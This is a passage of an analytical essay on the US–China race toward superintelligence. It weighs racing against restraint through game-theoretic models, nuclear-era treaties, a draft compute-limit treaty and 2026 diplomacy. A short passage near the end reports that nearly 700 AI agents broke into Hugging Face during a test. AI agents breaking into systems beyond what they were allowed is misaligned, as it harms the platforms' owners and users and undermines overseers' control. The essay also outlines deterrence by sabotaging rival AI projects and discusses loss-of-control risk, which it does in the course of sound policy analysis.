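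Advocates of racing can answer the other two objections only by returning to the first premise. If China will build superintelligence anyway, the choice is between an American project and a Chinese one, either of which might escape control or give one group too much power. Aschenbrenner prefers the American project, partly because he hopes the constitutional tradition would restrain whoever was in charge. That hope does not answer the objection about concentrated power, because a constitution restrains people only if someone else is strong enough to enforce it. But his argument requires only that the American project be safer than the Chinese one.

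Even a moderate risk of war can make racing riskier than holding back. Suppose, in Katzke and Futerman's example, that racing also brings a 15% chance of a ruinous war. The chance that the United States avoids both war and loss of control is then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. The chance of disaster is therefore 23.5%, compared with 20% from holding back.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Many people instead think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman assign each country a value of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their printed table gives 2 to the country that holds back and 0 to the one that races. Those values would make restraint the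 best choice in every case, which contradicts their text, so they presumably swapped the two numbers by mistake.

With that correction, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least one-ninth likely to do the same. More generally, if racing alone is worth *w*, the confidence it needs is

1 / (11 − *w*)

With a *w* of 2 this is 11%, and with a *w* of 8 it is 33%. If *w* is more than 10, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The model therefore does not refute the view that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, but it shows that the disagreement is about how much the three dangers reduce the value of winning.

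### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a government project to win a strategic monopoly. Such a project would probably gather the country's best researchers and chips in one desert compound, which satellites could easily find and missiles could reach. Many of the researchers would necessarily be Chinese citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would act against the project before it succeeded, partly because China would also suffer if the United States lost control of its system.

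Katzke and Futerman treat this likely reaction as a reason to seek an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such a reaction could keep the peace, much as the threat of retaliation has discouraged nuclear attacks, a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The two papers are not fully independent, since Katzke contributed to the draft of the Hendrycks paper.

A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the model's training, openly attack the cooling systems or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could not protect itself well. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

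They say they are describing a balance that may already exist, not recommending attacks. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI systems could begin to automate research inside data centres that already serve ordinary customers. Under this system, a mistake like the missile gap could lead a government to attack a project that posed no threat.

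Secret sabotage also has limited value as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attacker could hide what it had done. But a government that blames the failure on bad luck or its own engineers will try again, because it does not know that anyone is punishing it. An open attack makes the threat clearer but is more likely to start a war.

Sabotage may also be harder than they suggest. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear plants, took years to prepare and needed detailed intelligence about its target. Mateusz cites it as a reason to doubt that the United States could easily cripple a Chinese project, since China's technical staff is far larger and better educated than Iran's. The same doubt applies to a Chinese attack on American companies, although their security has been weak. But an attacker could eliminate a seven-month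 lead by delaying the project for seven months, without destroying it.

### What models of races predict

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of their AI. Before the Trinity test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper that Katzke and Futerman cite. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, and the first to finish causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, winning safely at 1, and another team winning safely at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the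 teams are to each other.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, and let *d* be the leader's head start as a share of the time that full precautions would cost. To overtake a leader with precautions *s*, the other team must reduce its own to just below *s* − *d*, so it can expect about *s* − *d* from winning. It can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. It therefore stays behind only if

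*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader can't take more precautions than this without inviting the other team to overtake it. If full precautions take a year and the teams are as hostile as possible (*e* = 1), a leader six months ahead adopts half of them, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A leader two months ahead adopts a sixth, and the chance rises to 83%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why closely matched rivals take more risk.

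The result supports seeking a longer lead for safety, but halving the hostility between the teams has the same effect as doubling the lead. At a hostility level of *e* = 0.5, a leader six months ahead can take full precautions. If racing makes the other side more hostile, it can cancel the safety that the longer lead would have provided.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams, or giving teams more information about each other's abilities, can increase the danger. These results rest on strong assumptions: somebody always finishes, the winner takes everything, and nobody can steal the leader's work, attack the leader or negotiate a halt. The model reasonably describes what happens if two developers are determined to race, but it does not help to decide whether they should.

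### Whether a short lead can be decisive

The claim that leads are short is in some tension with the claim that winning is decisive. If rivals can still copy, steal and rediscover the leader's work when superintelligence arrives, they will have it too within a few months, and the leader's monopoly will end, as the US nuclear monopoly did in 1949.

Both beliefs can be true if progress suddenly becomes much faster. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead is worth almost six years of progress, roughly the gap between the language models of 2020 and those of 2026. That is a very large gap in AI, but progress would have to be about 34 times faster for the same lead to equal the 20 years of military technology in Aschenbrenner's example. He thinks a lead of months could be enough if the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

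Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing almost requires a sudden jump in AI capability. If one country pulled ahead gradually, its rivals would see themselves losing and could intervene, and much of the progress would spread to them anyway. Katzke and Futerman may be too confident about intervention, but their claim that progress would spread fits the record of AI so far.

A jump would not be enough by itself. The rival would also have to lose its usual ways of catching up, and the leader would have to turn better AI into real power within months, before the rival reached the same point and sped up too. The leader could avoid this time limit by using its initial advantage to disable the rival's project. That would extend the lead, but it would be a preventive attack on a nuclear power.

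The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are therefore greatest under the same conditions that make a short lead decisive. The third version of the argument is also weakest under those conditions. If AI makes several years' progress in a few months, a six-month pause gives up almost the whole advantage, so a government that believes the lead is decisive will be very reluctant to pause.

If a seven-month lead is not decisive, coming second by seven months is not a catastrophe. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States and gave up very little in the meantime. Someone who fears second place can reply that the Soviet Union was lucky that its rival did not want to start a war. Few Americans would have wanted to risk Stalin having a four-year monopoly. The case for avoiding second place therefore depends partly on how willing China's leaders would be to use an advantage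 that American leaders did not use, which we cannot learn from the history of the American monopoly.

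## The argument that a brief lead favours an early agreement

If a lead of a few months is too short to win anything decisive, its holder might do better to trade it for limits on both sides. Like the case for racing, this argument assumes that the lead will run out. The leader's bargaining power should run out with it, because a rival that has caught up no longer has to make concessions in return for the leader's restraint. Limits should also be easier to agree on while arsenals are small and few companies, laboratories or armed services depend on building more. The argument also assumes that each side can check whether the other is complying.

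People often tell the story of 1946 this way. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Soviet test of 1949 as "effectively closing the window" for a central atomic authority. Weaker measures followed, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They warn that delay makes monitoring harder, because chips spread to more places and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

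### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that in each year of a monopoly the leader gains 1 and the follower loses 1, and that the monopoly will last *L* years. Each side loses 10 in the arms race that follows. A deal would end the monopoly at once and have a 50% chance of preventing the race. The follower would lose *e* from inspections.

Without a deal, the leader can expect *L* − 10. With one, it can expect −5, which is half the cost of the race. It therefore prefers the deal if *L* is below 5. The follower can expect −*L* − 10 without a deal and −5 − *e* with one, so it accepts if *e* is below 5 + *L*.

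| Expected length of the monopoly | Leader's gain from the deal | Inspection cost at which the follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Four years | 1 | 9 |
| 20 years | −15 | 25 |

A government should want this deal if it expects its monopoly to last four years, as Bush and Conant roughly did, but not if it expects 20, as Groves did. But a shorter lead makes the follower less willing to agree, because the deal spares it fewer years of the monopoly. If inspections were a loss of 7 for Moscow, it would accept the deal with four years of the monopoly left and refuse with one.

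The result also depends on how likely the deal is to work. With four years left, the leader gains from the deal only if the chance of preventing the race is above 40%. An American official in 1946 who thought Stalin would cheat could have predicted the Soviet bomb perfectly and still rejected the deal. With seven months left, a chance of about 6% would be enough.

The example supports an agreement, but not necessarily an early one. The leader gains 1 for every year it puts off signing, so if the same deal will always be available, it should sign on the last day of its monopoly. Waiting a year is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of preventing the race by more than ten percentage points, if the follower loses interest in the meantime, or if the leader misjudges when its monopoly will end, as the United States did by almost four years.

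A long lead does not necessarily rule out a deal either. In the example, the leader gains from its monopoly exactly what the follower loses, so the deal's combined value to them is 10 − *e*, whatever the length of the lead. A leader with 20 years of its lead left would want at least 15 in compensation, and the follower would still gain from the deal if *e* was below 10. Because of the commitment problem, the follower would have to give something it could not take back later.

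Two features of AI change the numbers. First, if seven months alone with superintelligence would be worth more than 5, the leader should refuse the deal. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to negotiate is about this value. Second, the American lead in AI has no single end date. Chinese companies match each model after about seven months, but by then American companies have better ones. If the United States expects to stay seven months ahead for the next decade, and values that lead at 0.5 a year, it has as much to lose from a deal as a country with a five-year monopoly.

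### The treaties of 1963 to 1972

The nuclear agreements that lasted all came after the monopoly. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in an interim agreement and limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Cameron (2020) quotes, later considered the early 1970s the high point of arms control.

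Some of these late agreements achieved a lot. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in the RAND study that Hatz reviews, attribute the NPT to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is likewise unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be and what they would gain from restraint. On this view, the follower would not sign until it had nearly caught up, which is close to the opposite of the argument for an early agreement.

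The timing of the 1963 and 1972 treaties only partly supports the view that agreement depends on equality. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in 1972, but in 1963 the United States was well ahead, and the Soviet Union had about 90 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each could already do the other terrible damage by 1963, so mutual vulnerability fits the dates better than equality does.

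Other things had changed as well. Stalin had died, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each could now watch the other from a distance. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, stresses that the 1972 agreements relied more on "national technical means", such as satellites, than on inspectors. These changes all came within about 20 years, so nobody can tell from the treaties alone which mattered most. If the satellites did, a follower in AI might accept limits well before it had caught up, provided each side could check compliance without sending people into the other's laboratories.

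The NPT and the 1972 agreement limited much less than the plans of 1946 would have. The NPT let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and the 1972 agreement froze missile launchers at a high level. The record suggests that agreements become easier to reach as a lead disappears, but that they can prevent less by then.

The United States also held a short lead when it signed the 1972 agreement. In 1970 it had begun deploying missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets, and the Soviet Union did not flight-test one until 1973. The United States kept limits on these warheads out of the agreement, which counted only launchers, and within a few years the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles. Whether Moscow would have accepted a ban while it was behind is uncertain, since a ban on testing would have left it without a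 technology the Americans had already mastered.

Negotiations also take a long time compared with how long AI leads last. In 1946 the United Nations commission took six and a half months just to approve a report. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements took two and a half years. A government that wanted to trade away a seven-month lead in AI would probably lose it before the talks ended, and would have to bargain with whatever lead it had by then. Chips may be better to bargain with, because the American advantage in computing power will probably last for years.

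### Whether major powers give up weapons they cannot replace

A more general objection applies whatever the timing. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If the paper is right, the offers of 1946 were unlikely to succeed at any stage of the monopoly, because the atomic bomb had no such substitute.

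Several treaties look like counterexamples, but most of them fit the claim:

- The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, then the most powerful weapons at sea. Navies could build cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers instead.
- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons. The major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological programme anyway.
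- The test ban of 1963 allowed both countries to go on developing weapons underground.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, but both countries had others that could reach many of the same targets.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the most promising counterexample to the claim that countries agree to limit a powerful technology only when they have a substitute for it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had another way to shoot down incoming missiles, yet both accepted tight limits on the only one available. But missile defences worked poorly in 1972, so they may not count as a powerful technology, and one could call the threat of retaliation the substitute. The claim is hard to disprove with definitions this flexible, and it covers only a few cases. Having a substitute is also not enough to produce an agreement, since the United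 States rejected the 1952 proposal to postpone the hydrogen bomb test although it had very large fission bombs.

It is unclear whether superintelligence has a substitute. A country that gave it up could still use ordinary AI for medicine, industry and much military work, and ordinary AI may be the better tool if nobody can control a superintelligence. But a government that expects superintelligence to be controllable and decisive will think it has no substitute.

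Emery-Xu and colleagues consider an adapted version of the NPT the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. Under it, a few countries would have the most advanced AI, follow rules on how to use it and share some of the benefits. This would do little about a race between the United States and China, since both would presumably be among those countries. The alternatives are verified limits on everyone or an international monopoly like the one proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits but would take more power from national governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of the three options is most feasible.

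### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues propose verified limits that apply to everyone, and give the full text of a possible agreement. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint council, and other countries would join.

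The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train R1, which came out in January 2025. People could keep using existing models.

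Countries would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would follow new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them. Countries would then move the chips to monitored sites, where inspectors would check whether they were being used to run old models or train new ones. The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide, and inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers.

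Scher and colleagues argue that this is workable because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But their limit is far below the frontier. Running at half its peak speed, one of Nvidia's B200 chips performs a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about five days and 100 in less than two months. Inspectors would therefore have to find quite small groups of hidden chips. A cheater who slightly exceeded the limit, though, would still have a model well behind the best of 2025, unless training methods had improved a lot. The low limit thus gives inspectors time to catch cheating before it becomes dangerous. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants similarly wanted a warning of a year or more.

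Researchers disagree about how far the comparison between chips and uranium holds. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) concluded from a study of nuclear verification that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear checks that have already worked, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who point out that chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. They add that anyone can copy a trained model once its weights are public, which has no nuclear equivalent. Tracking chips is therefore better at preventing new training than at controlling existing models.

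Inspectors could also learn too much. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the target knows about it, whereas explosives remain as useful after they have been counted. A list of a country's chip locations would also help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The problem is smaller than it was in 1946, since the largest data centres are already visible by satellite, and monitors might be able to measure what a chip is doing without reading the model it runs.

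The draft treaty avoids the worst feature of the 1946 plans, which required one side to disclose or disarm long before the other. The United States and China would both stop large training runs, and an appendix describes smaller steps that build up to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Chinese officials might still think it locks in an American advantage, because the United States would have many more chips for running the permitted models.

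They also admit that there is no political will for such a treaty. Other critics doubt that a nuclear model is the right starting point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the model raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Rules for hospitals or banks could prevent a lot of harm, but they would not slow a race between two governments.

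### Calls to slow down

A country can also slow down without a treaty, using its lead to work on safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would last longer because the runner-up would have stopped too, but if nobody else stopped, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

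Some of the people building AI have moved towards this view. In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for the technology. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still wanted cooperation mainly among democracies, as he had in 2024. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators.

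That first step could make an offer to China possible, though it is not itself an offer. Washington cannot promise limits that it has no way to check in its own companies, and evaluators who already work inside those companies could do part of the checking.

In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump, by contrast, calls the technology "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although he has also said that people have to watch it and be careful. The kind of treaty Scher and colleagues propose would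 require either that Trump change his mind or that someone else become president.

### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety, though not on limiting AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. Beijing presumably knows this too and, being behind, has a reason to say little, much as the Soviet Union did with Wallace's "two cards" in 1946.

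*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders signed no formal agreement on AI at a second summit, in Washington in September, but agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They scheduled the next round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders liked the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That position is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

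The incident channel is meant for cases like the one in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The channel would require little of either side and would not slow the AI race, but it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

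Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the relationship between the United States and China may not allow much more than these results. He says any talks on cooperation are complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This matches the follower's side of the example above, where the follower has less to gain from a deal when the lead is shorter.

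Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader aims in a speech in November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared tests would help with a later agreement, because the two governments could not limit dangerous capabilities without agreeing on how to measure them.

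Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that no major operation should start without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

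VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Even a written version would be very hard to check, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The agreement restricts how armies use AI but does not limit how capable the models become. It may still be worth having, because neither government wants an accidental war and neither would give up any of its position in the race.

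The United States was meanwhile trying to lengthen its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

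Washington could in principle offer to relax these controls in return for limits on AI that it could verify, but the value of such an offer is uncertain. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Trump suggested that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. By then, offering them would give Washington much less leverage.
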